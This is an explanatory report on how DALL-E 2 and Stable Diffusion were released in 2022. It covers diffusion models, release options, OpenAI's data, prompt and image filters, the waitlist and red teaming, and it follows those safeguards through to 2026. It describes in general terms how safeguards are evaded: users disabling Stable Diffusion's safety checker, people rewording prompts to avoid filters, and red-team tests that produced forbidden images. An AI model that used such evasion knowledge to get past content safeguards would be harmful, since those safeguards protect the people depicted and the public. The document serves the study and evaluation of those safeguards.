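# Prompt filtering and staged access in the release of image generators: DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

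## Image generators in 2022 and the ways to release them

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. Several organisations built powerful ones in 2022 and disagreed about public access to them. The AI company OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and kept it on its own servers, where it could choose its users and check their prompts. In August, the start-up Stability AI released a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion, as a file that anyone could download. Google announced Imagen in May but gave the public no access.

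### From noise to picture

DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen are all diffusion models: they start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture is left. They acquire this ability in training, which takes a vast stock of captioned pictures. Google used about 860 million for Imagen, according to Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. During training, software adds a known dose of noise to a picture and the model estimates what the noise was. The software compares the estimate with the truth and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next estimate will be slightly better. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the error that training reduces as the average of

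‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε is the noise, x_t is the picture at noise level t, and ε_θ(x_t, t) is the model's estimate of the noise.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the trained model estimates, and repeats. Rombach and colleagues give a range of 25 to 1,000 passes for the models of the time. The rough layout appears first and the detail later. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this progression as the defining difference from older methods, which went from noise to picture in one step.

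The prompt steers every pass. A text encoder, which is a separate network, turns the words into lists of numbers, and the image model takes these as a further input. DALL-E 2 uses CLIP for this purpose, an earlier OpenAI model that links text with images; *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, lists several earlier generators that researchers had steered with it. Imagen also relies heavily on a trick called classifier-free guidance. In a tenth of the training examples Google blanked out the caption, so that the model learned to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. When it makes a picture it produces both estimates and combines them:

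w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the caption and w is a number that the operator picks. At w = 1 the program uses only the captioned estimate. At w = 8 it takes eight times the captioned estimate and subtracts seven times the uncaptioned one, which exaggerates the difference the caption made. Saharia and colleagues found that a high w makes the picture fit the words better but also makes its colours unnaturally vivid, which they had to correct.

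All this takes a lot of computation if the model works on every pixel. Rombach and colleagues, at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, estimated that training the best earlier models would take a single high-end graphics processor 150 to 1,000 days. They trained a second network to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, ran the whole diffusion process on that grid, and expanded the result to full size in one final step. If the network shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. This technique, called latent diffusion, is why Stable Diffusion can run on a home computer.

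A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Imagen's main image network has two billion of them. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and some fairly standard code has a working generator. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the product as "a single file" of a few gigabytes.

A developer can add safeguards at three points. It can remove unwanted pictures before training, check the prompt before the model starts, or check the picture before the user sees it. Filtering the training data changes the weights, so its effect remains when the weights are copied. However, someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, to teach it what the filter kept out. Checks on prompts and finished pictures are separate programs that work only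 as long as whoever controls the computer chooses to run them.

### Six levels of access

Who controls the computer that runs a model depends on how the developer releases it. The usual classification of release options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which distinguishes six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman, who wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, argues that each step towards openness makes outside research easier and risks harder to control.

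When a developer keeps a model fully closed, only its staff can study the model, and outsiders see only the samples the company picks. The company has no public use to block and nothing to withdraw, but nobody independent can check its claims about the system.

Staged release, Solaiman's next level, spreads access over time so that the developer can look for harm between steps. OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest nine months later, because it feared uses such as fake news and impersonation. The company reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), but conceded that its monitoring could miss skilled groups such as state agencies.

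A hosted service runs on the developer's servers. Users send prompts and receive pictures, so they can test the model's behaviour but cannot inspect its internals. The developer sees every request and can refuse it, close an account or tighten a filter for all users. Access through a programming interface (API) works similarly, except that other companies' software sends the requests. Researchers can run tests in bulk and sometimes fine-tune the model, while the developer can still track customers, cap their usage or cut them off.

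Anyone who downloads a model can inspect, run and alter it without the developer seeing what they do. Solaiman notes that users can more easily weaken or disable content filters on such a model, and that a licence forbidding certain uses is hard to enforce when nobody can monitor them. A fully open release adds the training data and the remaining components, which helps auditors a good deal but takes little further control from the developer, who gave up most of it by releasing the weights. For this reason, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are broadly available, whatever else the developer keeps back.

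Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale, because it describes the pace of a release, while the other levels describe where the model is and how much of it outsiders can reach. GPT-2's staged release ended with a public download, while DALL-E 2 went from a few users to millions without leaving OpenAI's servers. This difference matters for safety because a developer can undo a stage only if it still controls access to the model. Stability AI also began in stages, but according to Solaiman, the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

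Making a model available for download does not mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper that builds on the gradient, separates release from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and how useful the model is. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate can do little with a model that needs a data centre, even if the weights are free. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and produced a picture in seconds, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Hany Farid, a specialist in faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, said in KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'* that getting a copy to run took "all of an hour".

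### What a developer can take back

A hosted service differs most from open weights when the developer changes its mind. OpenAI could alter DALL-E 2 or switch it off, and it removed the model from its API on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. This was the routine retirement of an old product with six months' notice, but OpenAI reserves the right on the same page to give less notice where safety requires it.

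The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot roll back every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. In August 2024, Runway removed an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had called that version the most popular model for making explicit imagery. Runway described the removal as planned housekeeping. It came days after a Berkeley researcher had asked the company why the model was still public. Another account posted a copy on the same website, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for that copy labels it a mirror of the withdrawn original.

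Removal still takes away the official download, which is the easiest route for casual users, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. OpenAI has retired DALL-E 2, the more heavily guarded of the two 2022 models, from its API, while the lightly guarded Stable Diffusion still runs on any suitable computer.

### The developers of 2022

OpenAI had shown the first DALL-E in January 2021. Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported the announcement of its successor, DALL-E 2, on 6 April. According to OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, evaluators preferred the new system for photorealism in 88.8% of comparisons. OpenAI used filters and human review with the model and gave people access gradually.

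In Google's own tests, human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL-E 2. When they saw an Imagen picture beside a real photograph, they judged Imagen's more realistic about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. Google did not release the code or a public demonstration. Saharia and colleagues gave misuse, including harassment and misinformation, as one reason, and also cited problems with the training data and the model's output. Part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's own checks found that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The company said it would look for a way to balance outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted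 access. Farid told KQED that he had asked for access as a forensic scientist and been unable to get it.

Google published a detailed account of how Imagen works, and others can use a published method without access to the model. Boris Dayma, a machine-learning researcher in Houston, built DALL-E Mini, a free web tool, after reading OpenAI's description of the first DALL-E. He told TIME's *Fun AI Apps Are Everywhere Right Now* that he could not have done it without the company's paper. By mid-2022 more than 200,000 people a day were using the tool, and in June he and his fellow developers renamed it Craiyon at OpenAI's request. The tool was open, but its pictures were crude and glitchy, and Dayma argued that this made it safe because nobody would mistake them for photographs. His argument was reasonable for DALL-E Mini, but it would not hold for an open tool that made realistic pictures.

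Midjourney, another newcomer, offered a hosted generator that people used by messaging a bot on the chat service Discord. Its open beta, a public trial, began in mid-July, according to VentureBeat.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion was an open image generator that produced good images. The company worked with Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of Runway, both from the team that had invented latent diffusion and already put its own trained models online. EleutherAI and LAION, two groups committed to open research, also supported the project, and LAION supplied the training images. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI published the code and gave access to academic researchers (Kirn, 2022, *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*), who numbered just over a thousand (ETCentric, 2022, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*). The public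 release followed on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *22nd August 2022*).

OpenAI gave the dates of its release steps in four posts from 2022: Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, *DALL·E now available in beta*, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* and *DALL·E API now available in public beta*. The live version of the waitlist post lists the first preview under March, but an archived copy (OpenAI, 2022) lists it under April, which fits the press reports.

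| Date in 2022 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 | Kahn |
| May | Google describes Imagen and withholds it | Saharia and colleagues |
| 18 May | OpenAI plans to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist | Jang |
| June | DALL-E Mini becomes Craiyon | TIME |
| Mid-July | Midjourney opens its beta to the public | VentureBeat |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting one million people to the DALL-E 2 beta | OpenAI |
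| 10 August | Stability AI opens Stable Diffusion to researchers | Kirn |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion | Willison |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops the DALL-E 2 waitlist | OpenAI |
| 3 November | OpenAI opens the DALL-E API in public beta | OpenAI |

In the week that OpenAI dropped its waitlist, KQED published Farid's assessment of the releases. He praised OpenAI's safeguards as thoughtful but said that in some ways they no longer mattered, because "it's the lowest common denominator that matters". He overstated the case when he said Stable Diffusion had "zero guardrails", since it came with a safety checker, although users could turn it off. His main claim is harder to settle. An unfiltered alternative existed after 22 August, but its existence does not show whether the people OpenAI turned away used it, or how many people would never have bothered.

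Kapoor and colleagues framed the general problem as one of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In 2024 they found that research on open models was mostly too thin to measure it. The same test applies to safeguards such as DALL-E 2's filters and waitlist, whose value depends on how much harm they still prevented once anyone with a decent graphics card could run Stable Diffusion instead.

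## How DALL-E 2's filters worked

OpenAI applied DALL-E 2's first safeguard when it chose the model's training images. The other safeguards acted on each request. Software checked the prompt, any image the user uploaded and the finished image. Human reviewers looked at what the software flagged, and users who broke the rules could lose their accounts.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Internet collections that large contain pornography and gore, and a model trained on such images can generate more of them, sometimes in response to a harmless prompt. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains how OpenAI removed graphic violence and sexual content before training.

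Nobody can sort hundreds of millions of pictures by hand, so OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that estimate whether a picture belongs to a category. Its staff defined each category and gathered a few hundred pictures, some that belonged to it and some that did not. They then improved the classifiers by active learning, a method in which people label more pictures chosen to address the classifier's weaknesses.

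To reduce false alarms, the team set the classifier to flag almost anything that might be violent or sexual, and asked people to label what it flagged. Most of these pictures were harmless, and the team used the new labels to train the classifier not to flag similar ones. This also meant that labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures. But labelling could not uncover pictures the classifier missed, because people saw only the ones it had flagged.

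To find violent or sexual pictures that the classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different portion of the labelled pictures, and tested each version on the rest. Software then searched the whole collection for pictures that resembled the ones repeatedly missed, and people labelled the results. On OpenAI's computers, this took minutes rather than hours or days.

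OpenAI still had to decide how strict to make the filter. A stricter filter has higher recall, the share of all the bad pictures that it catches, but usually lower precision, the share of the removed pictures that are actually bad. OpenAI chose recall because it reasoned that fine-tuning could always add something new to a finished model, while removing something the model had already learned is much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the training data, and most of those pictures did not violate the content policy.

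OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, its earlier text-to-image model. It trained one version on the full data and another on the filtered data, with identical settings, and prompted both versions for explicit and graphic images. The filtered version generally produced less of this material, though OpenAI didn't say how much less. It may still have produced some, which is one reason to check prompts as well.

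### The side effect and its repair

The GLIDE comparison revealed a problem that OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so that even a perfect filter for sexual content would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. To check the effect on the whole collection, the team counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the filtered captions would contain about 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man". This change is much smaller than the one in the pictures of chief executives, so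 the word count, which OpenAI called a proxy, is at best a rough guide.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance caused by filtering by making some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. It illustrated the idea with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If there are 100 photographs of each, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs, a model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs would draw cats twice as often as dogs. Doubling the error that the training software records for every dog restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing each dog twice.

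Real pictures do not come in two neat kinds, so OpenAI needed a way to set the weights without listing every category. It trained another classifier for this. The team drew pictures at random from the original and the filtered collection, with equal chances, and the classifier estimated which collection each picture had come from. The weight of a picture in training was then

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

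where the top line is the estimated probability that the picture came from the original collection and the bottom line is the probability that it came from the filtered one. The two add up to 1. If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the original collection, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the original as in the filtered data, so each survivor has to stand for four.

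The formula also gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up half of the original collection and a third of the filtered one, so the probability that a dog photograph came from the original is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Cats make up half of the original collection and two thirds of the filtered one, so the same calculation gives each cat photograph a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog photograph.

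The method works only if the second classifier is fairly weak. A very powerful one would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes. It would then give the same weight to every picture left in the training data, since the filter had passed them all, and the weights would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, which could recognise broad kinds of picture but could not tell for certain whether the filter would have removed a particular one.

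When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, it produced images much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the problem. The caption counts also improved for most of the words the team checked. The reductions for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% and −1%, but OpenAI lists the two words in a different order from its earlier figures, so it is unclear which number belongs to which word.

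Reweighting the training data could correct only the bias that filtering had added. The unfiltered model already drew too many male chief executives, so even a perfect correction would leave the filtered model with that bias. OpenAI said the bias in the original data was a separate and harder problem.

OpenAI made one more change to the data, for privacy and copyright reasons. Earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced a training picture exactly, which matters if the picture is a photograph of a real person. The team ran 50,000 captions from the training data through a model and found a few hundred copies, almost all of them simple graphics. Every copied picture had many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock face showing different times.

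OpenAI sorted the pictures into clusters of similar ones and looked for duplicates within each cluster, because comparing every picture with every other would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. In a trial with 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Repeating the sorting five times, with different cluster boundaries, raised the figure to 97%. Removing duplicates eliminated almost a quarter of the data, far more than the filters for sex and violence did, yet human judges slightly preferred the resulting model's pictures. When the team ran the 50,000 captions again, it found no copies.

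### From the prompt to the ban

OpenAI's content policy set the rules for DALL-E 2's users. The policy began by forbidding images that were "not G-rated", as the Mozilla Foundation quotes it. G is the American film rating for all ages, so the policy ruled out a great deal of ordinary art as well as pornography.

A prompt filter checked the text before the model started, and a similar filter checked uploaded pictures. If either detected a likely violation, OpenAI refused to make the image. The Decoder, a technology news site, also listed limits on the number of images as a safeguard. These limits slow down anyone who wants to try many wordings or produce pictures in bulk.

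OpenAI tuned the prompt filter, like the training-data filter, to catch too much rather than too little. It acknowledged in a help page, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, that the filter would sometimes flag innocent prompts. For example, when the Mozilla Foundation's writer asked for DALL-E 2's "feelings for environmental degradation", the service refused and showed a notice about the content policy. The help page describes suspensions as automatic. A person reviewed each one afterwards, and OpenAI restored the account if the suspension was unjustified.

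OpenAI changed its rules on faces several times in 2022. At first it asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, which Jang believed had been effective. On 21 June a user announced that OpenAI now allowed such sharing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, the company said it could now block attempts to depict public figures, so the faces belonged to people who did not exist. In July OpenAI said that during the preview it had started rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of celebrities and politicians.

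The restriction on uploads protected private people better than the prompt filter did. A filter can block a list of famous names, but no list includes somebody's classmate or former partner, and the model could not have produced their likeness from a name anyway. To fake a picture of such a person with DALL-E 2, a user would have had to upload a photograph. OpenAI lifted this restriction in September and let users upload and edit faces. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that the company told users by email that it had built "new detection and response techniques" against misuse. Protection for private people then depended on checks that outsiders could not examine.

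The July announcement also dealt with the bias that the reweighting had left alone. When a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter", OpenAI applied a technique "at the system level" to make the people in the pictures more varied. It did not describe the technique, but a change at that level alters how the service handles the request and leaves the trained model unchanged. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting figure, but if the number compares two shares, at most about 8% of the judgements can have been favourable before the change, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The multiple is large partly because the earlier pictures were so uniform.

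Software also monitored the images that users made and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers. If a reviewer confirmed a violation, OpenAI deactivated the account. This stopped the account from making more images, but by then users had already downloaded or shared some of the images that broke the rules.

### The figures of May 2022

Jang published some results of this monitoring on 18 May 2022, about six weeks after the preview began. Users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or shared publicly, and its reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Confirmed violations were at most about 0.015% of the downloaded or shared images (0.05% × 0.30).

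Jang did not say how many images people had downloaded or shared. If it was all 3 million, OpenAI had flagged at most 1,500 and confirmed at most about 450, or about 45 if people had downloaded or shared only one in ten. The Decoder reported the figures under the headline *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant*.

These figures are not enough to support that conclusion, because they omit the requests that the prompt filter refused. A refused prompt produces no image, so it appears neither among the violations nor in the total. The 0.015% would be the same whether thousands of users had asked for pornography and been refused or almost nobody had asked.

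The figures also exclude violations that the monitoring missed. Reviewers judged only what the software had flagged, and Jang didn't estimate what share of violations it caught. If 450 cases were confirmed, the total would be 500 if the software caught 90% of violations, but 4,500 if it caught 10%. The figures also leave out images that people copied by screenshot.

The early users were also a selected group. OpenAI had chosen them itself or taken them from a waitlist, and they had reason to follow the rules because they could lose access. The figures do show that about 70% of the flagged images were false alarms. Human review therefore mattered to users, who would otherwise have risked losing their accounts whenever the software wrongly flagged an image.

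### The charge of "safety theater"

Some critics, including people who were themselves worried about dangerous AI, dismissed filters of this kind as "safety theater" that makes nobody safer. They pointed out that a model behind a filter can still make the forbidden picture, even if the user doesn't get to see it. They added that if a company publishes its methods, someone else will probably build an unfiltered copy within months, and the harm will happen anyway through someone else's model. On this view, the filter exists to protect the developer from lawsuits and bad headlines, and the developer should say so.

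The critics also complained that software can't measure harm directly, so it relies on substitutes such as suspicious words, which innocent people use and determined people learn to avoid. They added that when companies describe blocking rude pictures as "AI safety", the public may come to regard all safety research as prudishness. The critics preferred to keep unwanted material out of the training data, so that nobody would feel censored. OpenAI did that as well, with the drawback described above.

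Users of DALL-E 2 could get only the pictures that OpenAI's servers sent them, so a filter could keep a picture from them even if the model was able to make it. Critics are right that such a filter merely hides what the model can do, but this matters less for a hosted service than they suggest. Their objection is stronger when the weights are open, because the user can remove the filter.

OpenAI later measured how much its filters stop in a much newer system, ChatGPT Images 2.0, which came out in April 2026. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) describes a test with 3,112 prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules, and OpenAI then counted how many of those each filter would have stopped.

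| Filter | Violating images caught | Violating images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter alone | 529 (77.2%) | 156 |
| Image filter alone | 598 (87.3%) | 87 |
| Both together | 658 (96.1%) | 27 |

The prompt filter, which irritates users most, caught 60 images that the image filter would have let through, and the image filter caught 129 that the prompt filter would have missed. The system stopped 96% of the forbidden images in a deliberately hostile test, so the safeguards had a real effect. The evidence is limited because OpenAI wrote the prompts, chose the grader and tested a system four years newer than DALL-E 2.

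The test also cannot show whether the critics are right about unfiltered copies. That depends on whether blocked users move to another tool, and a developer's statistics don't cover what users do after a refusal. Defenders of the filters reply that wrongly refusing an innocent user's picture does less harm than wrongly deleting a post on a social network, which silences a person. This is fair, but they concede that wrong refusals do some harm. OpenAI eventually came to think that the harm was too great.

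### DALL-E 3 and more layers

OpenAI kept the basic design for DALL-E 3, which it built into ChatGPT in October 2023, but moved some of the filtering from the training data to users' requests. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery. OpenAI wanted more training data and less of the bias against women that the strict filter had caused. It had used weights to correct DALL-E 2's data, but for DALL-E 3 it removed fewer pictures instead.

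Because the data filter was looser, the system relied more on its other safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse a request, classifiers checked the conversation, and blocklists caught particular words. ChatGPT then rewrote the prompt before the image model received it, removing the names of public figures and adding detail about the people in the scene. Finally, an image filter checked the result. OpenAI had found that harmless words could produce forbidden images, which a check on the text alone would miss.

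According to the system card, OpenAI first labelled the training pictures for its sexual-content image filter by their prompts, assuming that a sexual prompt meant a sexual picture. This was often wrong, so the team cleaned up the labels with Microsoft's image-recognition software and checked a sample of 1,024 pictures by hand to set the filter's threshold.

Pictures with only a small offensive area were also hard to detect. OpenAI made artificial examples by pasting part of a sexual image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless patches into harmless pictures so that the classifier would not just learn to recognise pasting. The original classifier recognised one of 64 difficult pictures, while the final version recognised 50. Cleaner labels contributed to the improvement, as did examining three sections of each image instead of only the centre. On a separate test, the final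 version still wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless pictures, down from 22%.

The system also reran a prompt if the filter detected sexual content that the user might not have wanted. On the second run, it used the classifier to steer denoising away from such content. On a set of innocent prompts that risked producing suggestive images, the share of suggestive results fell to 0.7%.

OpenAI tested its protection of public figures with two sets of 500 prompts. The first set was artificial and asked for public figures. An early version produced one in 2.5% of its images, and the released version produced none. The second set consisted of difficult prompts from real early users. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these and the image system refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still led to a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures of somebody else. The prompts from real users were therefore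 harder to handle than the artificial ones.

Rewriting prompts to add diversity also caused problems. One prompt described tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potato farms. The result included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potatoes, because the software had added diversity to a prompt that did not mention people.

The system card also reports that OpenAI had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 for misinformation over the previous year. This is mildly reassuring, but like the May 2022 figures, it depends on what the company could detect.

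### The looser rules of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator that was part of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. The new generator could make photorealistic pictures and transform pictures users supplied. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) that these abilities brought new risks, but it still relaxed its rules.

In the biggest change, OpenAI stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out, according to the addendum passage that Willison quotes. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, along with erotic, hateful and violent material that broke its policies. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 had protected politicians by default, but now politicians had to know about the opt-out list and ask to be on it.

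Joanne Jang, who had written the May 2022 update and now led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) why the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach that aimed to prevent real-world harm. She argued that AI company employees should not decide what other people may create, a point that resonated with Willison (2025). She also thought that developers give too much weight to imagined disasters and too little to small everyday benefits such as jokes, and that they rarely count the good things that refusals prevent.

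Some of Jang's examples are quite persuasive. The earlier system had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. Jang wrote that these refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. Because swastikas have a place in history lessons, OpenAI would try to recognise harmful uses instead of banning the symbol. OpenAI kept stronger protections for anything that involved people under 18.

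Her case for the opt-out list is weaker. She presented it as a way to avoid judging who is "important enough" to deserve protection. But OpenAI could also have avoided that judgement by asking for consent, which would have protected everyone by default. In an April 2025 comment, writers at the University of Technology Sydney observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. They also warned that an easier, more powerful and less restricted tool would add to fears about deepfakes, or realistic fakes of real people (UTS, 2025).

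Jang expected people to say that OpenAI was lowering its standards, which she thought was unfair to the research and debate behind the decision. She also credited better technical tools, which could separate harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. That is plausible, given the progress from DALL-E 2's filters to DALL-E 3's. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition from less restrictive rivals, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, may also have put OpenAI under pressure.

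### The filters in 2026

OpenAI released its current generator, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. People now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that rate, they make as many images in less than eight minutes as DALL-E 2's users had made by May 2022. If OpenAI flagged 0.05% of today's images for human review, its reviewers would receive two million every week.

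Software therefore has to make most of the decisions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the safeguards of the version before the current one. OpenAI still filters the training data, now partly to remove personal information. A language model checks each request against the company's policies before the image generator receives it. A second model, trained to reason about the policies and the user's intent, then examines the prompt together with any uploaded picture, and later the finished image. Examining the prompt and the picture together helps catch malicious edits, because each may seem harmless alone. OpenAI suspends some accounts for repeated misuse.

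The company tested both versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts it designed to produce forbidden pictures. The percentages below are the share of those prompts that led to an unsafe image the safeguards failed to stop.

| Type of prompt | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
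| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

Most of the numbers improved, but OpenAI noted that none of the differences was statistically significant. The fall in the extremism figure from 2.56% to zero, for example, may represent a single image in a set of 39. The percentages are also a poor guide to everyday use, because few ordinary users write prompts designed to break the rules.

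Outside testers still defeat current filters in some of their attempts. NewsGuard reports getting false images of candidates in the American midterm elections in 80% of its tests of OpenAI's generator (*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). Ahmed and Doyle retested six generators and found real improvement at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). NewsGuard's 80% and OpenAI's 0.35% for political prompts are not directly comparable, since each organisation chose its own prompts and set its own definition of failure.

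## The waitlist and the widening of access

DALL-E 2's filters could not catch everything, so OpenAI also limited how many people could use the system. A few hundred people had access in April 2022. By the end of September, anyone could sign up, and OpenAI had dropped its early restrictions on commercial use and realistic faces.

### The red team and the first 400 users

In February 2022, two months before the announcement, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" DALL-E 2, or look for its flaws and ways to misuse it. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users, which OpenAI did. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, told KQED that OpenAI had consulted people from universities and civil society organisations about disinformation, bias, violent content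 and harmful imagery of children. OpenAI went on to use external red teaming regularly, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) traces the practice back to DALL-E 2 and lists published accounts of it for five later systems.

OpenAI later gave the size of the first group as 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", while Vox reported about 400 people. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out its own employees, which would explain most of the difference. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, OpenAI had set a limit of 400 and gave 200 of those places to employees. Of the other 200, 165 went to "company friends", a group that included board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of the staff, and ten went to creative professionals. If OpenAI filled every place, that left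 about 25 for researchers.

OpenAI kept the group small so that people could review the pictures users made. Early users could not use DALL-E 2 commercially, and OpenAI asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces. "This is not a product," Mira Murati, then OpenAI's head of research, said in The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022). She said the purpose was to understand what the system could do and build in protections.

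### From April to November

The live version of OpenAI's September post dates the preview, the weekly intake and the beta a month too early. The table below uses the dates from OpenAI's announcements at the time, which match those in the archived copy of the post. OpenAI announced its two changes to the rules on faces by email, so those dates come from press reports and a user's blog.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rule on faces | Use that OpenAI reported |
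|---|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 outsiders and 200 staff | No sharing of realistic faces | None |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | No change | 3 million images in total |
| 21 June | No change | Sharing allowed, but no uploads of faces and no public figures | None |
| 20 July | One million people invited over the following weeks | No change | None |
| 19 September | No change | Uploading and editing of faces allowed | None |
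| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | No change | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
| 3 November | Also users of other companies' apps | No change announced | 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

In May, Jang reported that OpenAI had improved its text filters and adjusted the software that detected violations. She kept the rule against sharing realistic faces and hoped to admit people faster as the company learned more and gained "confidence in our safety system".

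A month later OpenAI let its testers share realistic faces of people who did not exist. Its email, which a tester passed to Vice, shows that the service also began refusing uploads of faces and blocking all public figures, where it had previously blocked only political figures.

When the beta began on 20 July, OpenAI started charging for heavy use and gave users the right to sell their pictures, including those they had made during the preview. Each user received 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in every later month, and each credit bought four pictures from one prompt. Another 115 credits cost $15, or about three cents a picture. OpenAI said that it had made its filters more accurate, and that early users' reports of biased and sensitive pictures had helped it design and test its new technique for making the people in pictures more varied.

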